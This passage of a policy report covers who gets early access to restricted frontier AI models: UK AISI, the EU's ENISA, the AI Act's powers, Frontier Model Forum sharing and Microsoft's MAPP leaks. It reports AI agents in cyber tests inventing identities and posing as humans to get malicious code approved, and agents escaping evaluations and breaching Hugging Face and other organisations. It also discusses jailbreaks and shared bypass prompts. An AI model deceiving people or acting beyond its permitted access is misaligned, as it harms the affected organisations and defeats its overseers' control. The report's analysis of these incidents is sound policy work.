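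Release can also make some information more dangerous to share. Suppose the testers kept the prompts that got past the model's safeguards. Hardly anyone could have used those prompts if they had leaked in May, but every customer could have used them in June. The danger from working prompts may be greatest just after release. Thurnherr separates results before release from results after it, but puts detailed methods in the gray area without making that distinction.

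A staggered release is harder to fit into Thurnherr's categories, which assume that a model becomes available on a single date. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations and to nobody abroad, so the model counted as released for an American bank with access but not for UK AISI. The paper also treats the British and American institutes as jointly deciding what to give everyone else, but that September Britain was itself asking for early access to a model, which is in the tier that Thurnherr would reserve for trusted allies.

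### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, two months after the US government lifted its June order against foreign use of the two earlier models. Only approved partners in Project Glasswing could use it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, said that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had access. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

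Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, had been trying since July to arrange a meeting with the institute. In a letter of 7 September to its director, Henry de Zoete, he complained that the institute had finally proposed a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Later that month, de Zoete wrote to Byrne about access to models. He said Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a line quoted by Mint, he said the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", though that range need not include every important model.

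On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed senior official said that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". As Stan reports, a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, but neither company would comment and the White House did not reply.

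The official's description of the policy is hard to assess. UK AISI had access to Mythos and Fable before their release in June and to GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or American agencies had previously finished early enough for UK AISI to get access before release. It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did. That is plausible, since Anthropic's launch announcement said it was coordinating with the US government about giving access to more partners, including foreign ones. But Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request.

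On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. In a speech in London the next day, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said ministers had been working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said some of this work took place at the UN in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles held in Scotland. The word "retain" allowed him to announce a success without admitting that access had been lost. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access on a wider basis.

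Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

| Question | Confirmed on the record | Reported by the press |
|---|---|---|
| Did UK AISI have Mythos 5.1 at launch? | No. De Zoete told Parliament that no organisation outside the US had it | Anthropic declined to submit it and gave the institute no explanation |
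| Did the White House ask for a delay? | Neither government has published a request | Yes, according to unnamed American sources and a British official |
| Why? | The White House gave no public reason | To secure US systems first, and "because they're American companies" |
| Did Washington reverse its position? | Narayan said the institute would have access after talks with the US government | Yes, after lobbying by Narayan |
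| Which models did the institute then test? | Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon | The press named no others at the time |

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the British account, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named was Google's. The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the gap was 40 days if the institute received the model in October, which Narayan did not say.

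### Since October

On 13 October, two days after the reported reversal, Byrne's committee questioned de Zoete and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's representative said that if UK AISI or the British intelligence services warned that a model was dangerous, the company would treat the warning as a top priority and could halt the model's training or release. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if either body produced convincing evidence. Both added that they do not always control a model that another company hosts, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. These promises were useful, but the institute would struggle to produce convincing evidence about a model it could not test.

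Later that month the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The money helps the institute hire better testers, which gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't give the institute a right to access their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British regulation.

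A statute would be of limited help. Parliament could require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. But if the US government then told the company to wait, the company would have to disobey one government or delay its British launch. The rule would also not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain.

Testing before release may also come too late. In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November, the institute's leaders warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never sell some of them. Governments could therefore learn what AI can do long after its developers do. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the letter drew on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers, and the institute's leaders acknowledged that many of the figures were the developers'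 own estimates.

There is now better evidence that the institute still has access to OpenAI's models. On 1 December it published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest hacking exercise, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The exercise took five months to build and secure. Both models completed it, and GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) notes that no human defenders were present and that the models ran without their usual safeguards against helping with attacks. The institute would almost certainly have needed OpenAI's cooperation to run them without those safeguards. It says it also plans to test other companies' models on the exercise.

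### American systems first, or risks across borders

The American argument is stronger than the remark about American companies suggests. A model that finds software flaws well is most useful to defenders who get it before attackers do. Narayan said that two British pilot projects using frontier AI had helped find and fix over a thousand vulnerabilities in government systems, so a few weeks' head start could help defenders a lot. Each additional organization with access to the model also makes a leak a little more likely.

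In August, UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken harmful actions during its cybersecurity tests. One agent invented online identities and posed as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website. Narayan told The Indian Express that the actions failed and that the institute quickly stopped them. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own evaluations, so these incidents are no reason to single out the UK institute. But an official in Washington could reasonably want American systems patched before more people began experimenting with a stronger model.

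The argument supports giving American defenders a head start, but it isn't obvious why British testers must wait in the meantime. UK AISI's testing would not stop an American bank from fixing its software. By the time Politico reported the request, a group of American organisations had had access to Mythos 5.1 for three weeks, and adding one more government laboratory would not have increased the risk of a leak much.

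A head start also needs an end date. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models had been four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders have roughly half a year before attackers can get similar abilities without going through a company. Three weeks of American priority would use a small part of that time, but the reported request had no stated limit.

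The British replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders". This argument gained some support soon afterwards, on 22 October, when governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. If US agencies had found those flaws first and quietly repaired only American sites, sites everywhere else would have stayed open to attack, and anyone who obtained the repaired code could have worked out where the flaws were.

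But the British reply also applies to Kenya, or to any other country that uses the same software. It supports a claim to quick warnings and repairs, which is different from a claim to the model itself. The case for giving UK AISI the model rests on what its testers can do with it. They have found serious gaps in every leading model they have tried, and in 2024 their results for o1 contradicted the American ones. If US agencies test alone, they lose that second opinion on models the American public will use.

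A fixed order of testing could largely satisfy both claims. US agencies would receive a model first, and UK AISI would receive it a set number of days later, but always before general release. The voluntary 30-day period in the June executive order could serve as the US testing period. Narayan announced no such timetable in October. Without one, the White House could ask for another delay as informally as it reportedly did in September, and the companies would again have to decide whether to comply.

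## The European Union's request for access to Mythos

Like Britain, the European Union wanted to test Mythos for itself. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. Anthropic chose who could use these models through its Project Glasswing programme, so EU officials had to persuade the company to give them access. They expected the EU's AI Act to give them more leverage from August, but the law probably did not get them access any sooner.

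### How Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave about 50 partners access for defensive use only. They included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

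On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on each organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and many maintained software that others rely on.

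Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not describe them. Anthropic also declined to name the new members, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. Outsiders therefore could not check how strictly the company applied its criterion.

Anthropic said it had worked closely on the expansion for several weeks with US officials, existing partners, the security industry and open-source maintainers. It did not say whether the officials could reject a candidate. President Trump's executive order of the same day invited developers to do roughly what Anthropic was already doing by consulting officials.

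Going by the announcement, Glasswing judged organizations on their exposure and security but not their nationality, so a water company in Spain could qualify on the same terms as one in Ohio. By the start of June, Anthropic allowed members to share their findings with outsiders, including regulators and journalists. A European regulator could therefore learn about a flaw without having access to the model, but only if a member chose to share it.

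ENISA did not fit the scheme neatly. It advises and coordinates EU governments on cybersecurity and is not a major software supplier, so the damage from an attack on its own code is little reason to give it Mythos. The argument for giving it access was that it could warn and advise many organisations.

### ENISA's route to Mythos 5

By mid-May the European Commission, the EU's executive, had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but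 the company declined, citing short notice.

Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May. Techzine reported on 1 June that the agency was joining Glasswing, but this was premature. According to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, an ENISA source said that access was not yet confirmed. Another source said the two sides still had to agree on a framework for "secure access" at the European end. Neither side has published the terms they discussed. The concern is understandable, because anyone who stole ENISA's login could have used Mythos to look for flaws to attack.

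Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. The US order of 12 June, which barred foreigners from Mythos 5, complicated the talks. After Washington lifted the order, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

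On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency may use the model only for defence and did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received. A version with stricter safeguards would refuse more requests, so testers might underestimate what the underlying model can do.

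ENISA's assessment of EU cybersecurity, published in November, mentioned Mythos but did not yet count AI in its rating of the threat. It also included a survey in which 45% of companies that run IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). If repairs take that long, finding more flaws a few months sooner helps only a little. Anthropic also says that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and fixing flaws. The delay in access therefore probably harmed the EU's understanding of the model more than the safety of EU networks.

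### OpenAI's offer

Around 11 May, OpenAI made the Commission an unsolicited offer of access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who leads these talks for the company, wrote to make the offer. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, he said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. The offer had commercial appeal because it let OpenAI present itself as the cooperative alternative to a rival under pressure in Brussels.

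OpenAI made its offer before the Commission had decided who would use the model. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the department responsible for digital policy as possible recipients. He did not say how they would protect it, only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions. Press accounts of the offer mention no security condition set by OpenAI. Anthropic, by contrast, required new Glasswing members to meet its security standard first and restricted them to defensive work.

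In May, OpenAI's offer came only about two weeks before Anthropic's, but the gap widened afterwards. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that by 10 September ENISA had received GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later model than the one in Osborne's letter. Astra had come out only a week earlier. Some of this difference must reflect how willing each company was, but Anthropic also faced an export order that named its models and none of OpenAI's.

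### What the AI Act makes developers hand over

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The European Commission's AI Office applies the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the office on request. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

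A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how to comply. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk, and they must generally have the model tested by qualified outside evaluators. Measure 7.4 requires them to attach any available reports from those evaluators to the Model Report. So if UK AISI had given Anthropic a written evaluation of a model, it might eventually reach Brussels through the company.

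These duties began in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could only ask developers to meet them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the three powers the office gained on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code. Article 93 lets the office require changes to a model or, in the extreme case, its withdrawal from the EU market. Developers that ignore their obligations risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

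ENISA has none of these powers. Anthropic gave the agency access to Mythos by agreement, although The Next Web treated the agency's testing as an early example of the AI Act at work. Under Article 92, the AI Office would check whether Anthropic had complied with the law and how risky its model was, whereas ENISA's access is for defending computer systems. The European Commission said in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, that these two kinds of testing need different skills and resources.

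### Confidentiality under Article 78

When a company gives the AI Office its test results, Article 78 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the law to protect any confidential information in them. This specifically covers trade secrets, source code and matters of national security. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary for their task, and they must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it.

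Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with a regulator in a non-EU country where necessary, but only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection. If the company in California had to tell the AI Office about its pathogen flaw, the Commission could not use Article 78 to send the working prompts to a Japanese regulator without such an arrangement with Japan. Sharing them with UK AISI might be harder, even with an arrangement, because Article 78 refers to regulatory authorities and UK AISI tests models but does not regulate anyone.

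This is weaker than originator control in one respect, because the company cannot veto sharing. If the EU and Japan had a suitable arrangement, the AI Office could share the prompts over the company's objection. Article 78 also lacks anything like the American intelligence rule against taking legal action on shared material, so the AI Office could use the information to open a case against the company that supplied it. A developer might therefore tell a foreign testing institute things it would tell the AI Office only if legally required.

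### Whether the law could have opened access sooner

In May, Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. But the Commission could not have used those powers for most of the time ENISA was waiting.

| Period in 2026 | Could the AI Office demand access? | What else stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| April to 11 June | No | Anthropic gave Mythos only to partners it had chosen |
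| 12 to 30 June | No | Anthropic needed a US licence to serve foreign users |
| July | No | Anthropic kept Mythos 5 to approved US organisations |
| 2 August to 10 September | Yes, for models the Act covers | Mythos 5 was not on general sale |
| From 1 September, for Mythos 5.1 | Probably not | Anthropic offered it only to selected US organisations |

Even if the powers had started in April, they might not have applied to Mythos. The Act covers models placed on the EU market and exempts research and testing before that point. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told Parliament she hoped Anthropic would meet its Code commitments "if and when" it released Mythos to the general public. That suggests she did not think a limited release was enough to bring the model fully under the rules. The Commission could have argued otherwise, because the Act also covers models supplied free of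 charge for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. If any of Glasswing's members were using Mythos in Europe, that might have been enough.

In June, even a clear legal right to access would have been of little use to the EU. Anthropic would have had to choose between risking a European fine and breaking American export law. It would very likely have risked the fine, since it had just cut off all its customers to comply with the American order.

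The Commission's legal position was strongest in August. Fable 5, the public version of the same underlying model, had been back on general sale since 1 July. The Act regulates models, so the AI Office could have argued that selling Fable in Europe had put the underlying model on the EU market, and that the Office could examine that model without Fable's safeguards. This argument seems reasonable, but no court has tested it, and Anthropic could have replied that Mythos 5 was a separate product.

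Even if the argument had worked, using it would probably have taken longer than negotiating. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 less than three weeks after either date. In that time the office would have needed to get answers, find them insufficient, ask for the model and settle any dispute about the market. Its safety unit had a little over 40 people to do this, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

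The law may still have helped indirectly. When Anthropic made its offer in late May, it knew that the Commission would soon be able to investigate and fine it. The Commission has not said whether this pressure led to the agreement. OpenAI faced the same August deadline and volunteered its model at about the same time, so comparing the two offers doesn't show how much the deadline mattered. However, the release of Mythos 5.1 counts against Regnier's confidence, because ENISA did not get that version even though the AI Office had its new powers when it came out.

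### Requests since September

The AI Office has since used its power to demand information, mainly about AI agents that escaped from tests over the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies briefed the Commission in July, before it had any enforcement powers. They also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

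On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reported her saying that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The reporting duty does not help when a developer has not noticed an incident.

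The companies replied on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the technology blog KultureGeek. In early December, unnamed sources said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has not announced any findings or fines.

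Any case would test whether the Act applies to a model before release, the same question that made Mythos hard for the EU to access. Some lawyers argue that the exemption for research and testing covers these incidents because they happened during evaluations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that a Commission official accepts that the Act does not apply during testing, but says it does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the official is right, the AI Office could demand information about an unreleased model after it had caused trouble in Europe, but would still have no clear right to see a model like Mythos 5.1 beforehand.

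### The planned European criteria

The Commission is relying on persuasion to get access to restricted models. In its July Action Plan, it complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use the most capable models, and that developers seldom explain their criteria. It promised to publish a European Blueprint for structured access by the end of 2026, with criteria and security requirements for different kinds of recipient, such as public authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers. The Blueprint would also cover what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government withdrew access, as the United States had done in June.

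With published criteria, a European hospital or power company would know what to prepare, which it could not learn from Glasswing's announcement. Anthropic would also have an outside standard for deciding whether a European applicant is secure enough. But the Blueprint will be guidance that places no new obligations on developers, so Anthropic could accept all its criteria and still give the next model only to Americans.

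ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also building a secure platform, due at the same time, where European organisations can try out AI for cybersecurity. Participants will have to bring their own access keys, so an organisation that wants to test Mythos there must first get access from Anthropic.

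## Company agreements: the Frontier Model Forum and Microsoft's vulnerability programme

AI companies also share sensitive safety information with their rivals, for example through the March 2025 agreement between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. An older programme in the software security industry shows that shared information can leak. Since 2008, Microsoft has told security companies around the world about flaws in its software before releasing fixes. One Chinese partner leaked this information in 2012, and Microsoft has since investigated twice whether others did the same.

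### What the Forum's members share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share. Vulnerabilities are ways to get around a model's safeguards or corrupt its behaviour, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the information shared can include who is responsible and what methods they use. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

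Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum simply notified researchers who did similar work at the other firms.

Suppose the California company that found the pathogen flaw is a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's agreement covers the flaw because it is a vulnerability, but sharing is voluntary, so the company could keep quiet. If it shares, it sends the details confidentially, through the Forum's legal and technical arrangements, to the teams at other firms that work on that kind of problem. Those teams can try the prompts on their own models. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, strengthening safeguards and creating artificial training data to close a known safety gap. A recipient may not use the prompts to make its model better at biology. The Forum's public descriptions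 of the agreement include no deadline for warning the other firms.

The Amazon researchers who got past Fable's safeguards in June 2026 worked for one Forum member and had found a flaw in another member's model. The agreement covers findings of this kind, but it isn't publicly known whether Amazon used the Forum's channel. Anthropic and the US government then disagreed about how serious the flaw was.

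The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a way to settle such disagreements. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a scale that combines four scores: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably have scored low on added capability. The Forum still has to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

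In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes in biology or cybersecurity. The Forum said this had helped firms make their models safer. It did not say how many reports members had sent, how quickly they sent them or which firms contributed most, so outsiders can't tell whether all six take part equally.

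### Who can join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets three conditions for joining. A firm must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a record of taking safety seriously, which includes publicly acknowledging the risks, publishing guidelines for managing them, supporting outside evaluations and having a review process that can delay or stop a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

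A developer could meet the capability condition without matching the leaders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer half a year behind could qualify. UK AISI estimates that recent open-weight models lag by well under 12 months, at least at hacking. Most Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, so some of these laboratories could probably meet the condition.

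The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba have not joined the Frontier Model Forum, and neither have Elon Musk's xAI or the French developer Mistral. No published membership condition excludes firms because of their nationality. But representatives of the six members make up the Forum's board, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), so an applicant would presumably need its competitors' approval.

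The Forum wants to share information more widely. In February it planned a voluntary pilot with outside firms, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this and also exploring what it could share with governments. On 4 June its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that all the Forum's members were party to the agreement, but he did not mention any outside participants (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

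Three of the members have been cooperating more closely. OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027 that would have no government oversight.

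### Why rivals hold back

Competition law generally forbids rivals from coordinating their prices, output or launch dates, and regulators may suspect such coordination when rivals exchange commercially sensitive information. Suppose the California company tells the other five members that the pathogen flaw will delay its next model by six weeks, which lets them work out roughly when it will launch. If two of them then postpone their own models, a regulator might suspect an agreement to slow down, even if each was only checking for the same flaw. The company can avoid most of this risk by describing the flaw without mentioning its release plans.

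Trade secrets can be hard to remove from a safety warning. A useful report on a jailbreak explains why the safeguards failed, which may show a rival how the company built them. A company can also lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to protect the information, so it needs confidentiality terms before it sends anything. The Forum and its members' lawyers spent about a year working out what the agreement would cover and what legal protections it needed.

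These limits matter most when information has both safety and commercial value. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation of their models by Chinese competitors. The copies may lack the original's safeguards, which is a real safety concern. They are also cheap and take customers, and US officials reportedly estimated that they cost American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies were sharing only limited information because they were unsure what the antitrust guidance allowed.

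Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls. Eight days after he testified, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. All six Forum members are American companies, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a report shared only among members can still leave the United States. If the report contained controlled technology, the sender might need an export licence.

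### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its software before it releases the fixes. Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one Tuesday each month. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw, then attack customers who haven't installed the fix yet. An antivirus company that already knows about the flaw can update its product to block those attacks from the first day.

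Under the 2026 rules of Microsoft's vulnerability programme, an applicant must sign a nondisclosure agreement, sell security products that actively protect Microsoft customers and show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe. It must use the information it receives to develop its own protections. It must not make or sell tools for attacking networks, even for legitimate testing, and it must disclose any obligation to report vulnerabilities to third parties.

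Once admitted, a partner must show that it uses the information. Ten days after each monthly release, it sends Microsoft feedback on the data, and after 30 days it reports which flaws it built protections for and how those protections performed. Microsoft can suspend or expel partners that do not meet these requirements. This is a better check than most in the AI cases because it regularly tests whether a recipient still needs the information. Microsoft also publishes its criteria and its list of partners, whereas Anthropic did not name the organisations it added to Project Glasswing.

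How much notice a partner gets depends on its record and its legal obligations.

| Tier | Notice before the public repair | Which partners qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Those that a law or policy obliges to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Those with no such obligation |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data and have no such obligation |
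| Validate | Not published | Invited partners that help test Microsoft's guidance and have no such obligation |

Microsoft began treating reporting obligations strictly after the SharePoint attacks of 2025. Before then, most partners got 24 hours' notice and a smaller vetted group got up to two weeks, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). At least 19 of about 100 partners were Chinese.

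### One proven leak and two suspected ones

Microsoft has publicly confirmed only the 2012 leak of confidential partner data, which concerned a major flaw in Windows. It investigated and found that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, had broken its nondisclosure agreement. Wee announced in *MAPP Update* that Microsoft had expelled the company and strengthened its controls. In that announcement, Microsoft did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement.

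In 2021 Chinese state-linked hackers exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, and broke into tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft examined whether two Chinese partners had leaked details of the flaws, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Wire China. Microsoft has not publicly named the partners or announced a finding against them, so the leak remains a suspicion.

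The suspicion is stronger in the 2025 case. In mid-May a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document management software, at a hacking competition in Berlin. Microsoft notified MAPP partners about the SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and planned to release a fix on 8 July. It first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. At least three groups that Microsoft linked to China took part in the attacks. The victims included hospitals and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

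The Wire China's experts thought it highly unusual for several groups to attack at once just before the patch came out, and saw this as a sign of a leak. The three notices went out 14 days, five days and one day before the patch was due. If only the small vetted group received the first notice, the partners Microsoft trusted most had the longest time to leak the details.

But the evidence is circumstantial. Anyone who followed the Berlin competition knew that SharePoint had a serious flaw and could have started looking for it. One group might also have found the flaw independently and shared it with the others. China denied involvement in the attacks, and Microsoft would not discuss the progress of its investigation.

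FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) argues that Microsoft's later restrictions appear to confirm that Beijing was passing MAPP information to hackers. FDD is a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China. Its inference goes too far, because Microsoft had good reason to tighten the rules even if it could not find out how the attackers learned of the flaw.

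### When a government can demand the information

In July 2025, Microsoft stopped giving some partners proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a working attack. They now get only general written descriptions, according to Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. Microsoft confirmed the change on 20 August. A spokesperson said that it applied to partners in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

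A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. A partner could argue that it didn't discover a flaw that Microsoft told it about, but officials would not need to rely on this rule, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires companies to support and cooperate with intelligence work.

The Wire China found that 12 of the 19 Chinese partners were also official "technical support units" for a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Ten of the 12 were in a tier whose members submit at least 20 flaws a year.

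There is less evidence about what the Chinese government does with the flaws it receives. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, found that the ministry can see every flaw companies report under the 2021 rule. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hackers had been using more previously unknown flaws since the rule took effect, and suggested that the government might be stockpiling reported flaws. Risky Biz News cautioned at the time that nobody had found solid evidence for this. The timing is consistent with stockpiling, but Chinese hackers might simply have been getting better at finding flaws.

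Microsoft has a problem whatever the answer to that question. An antivirus company in Beijing could have joined MAPP in 2008, protected its customers well and never leaked anything, and then have an official ask it for Microsoft's latest notice in 2025. The company may break Chinese law if it refuses, and it may be able to comply without breaking its contract, because many nondisclosure agreements allow disclosures required by law.

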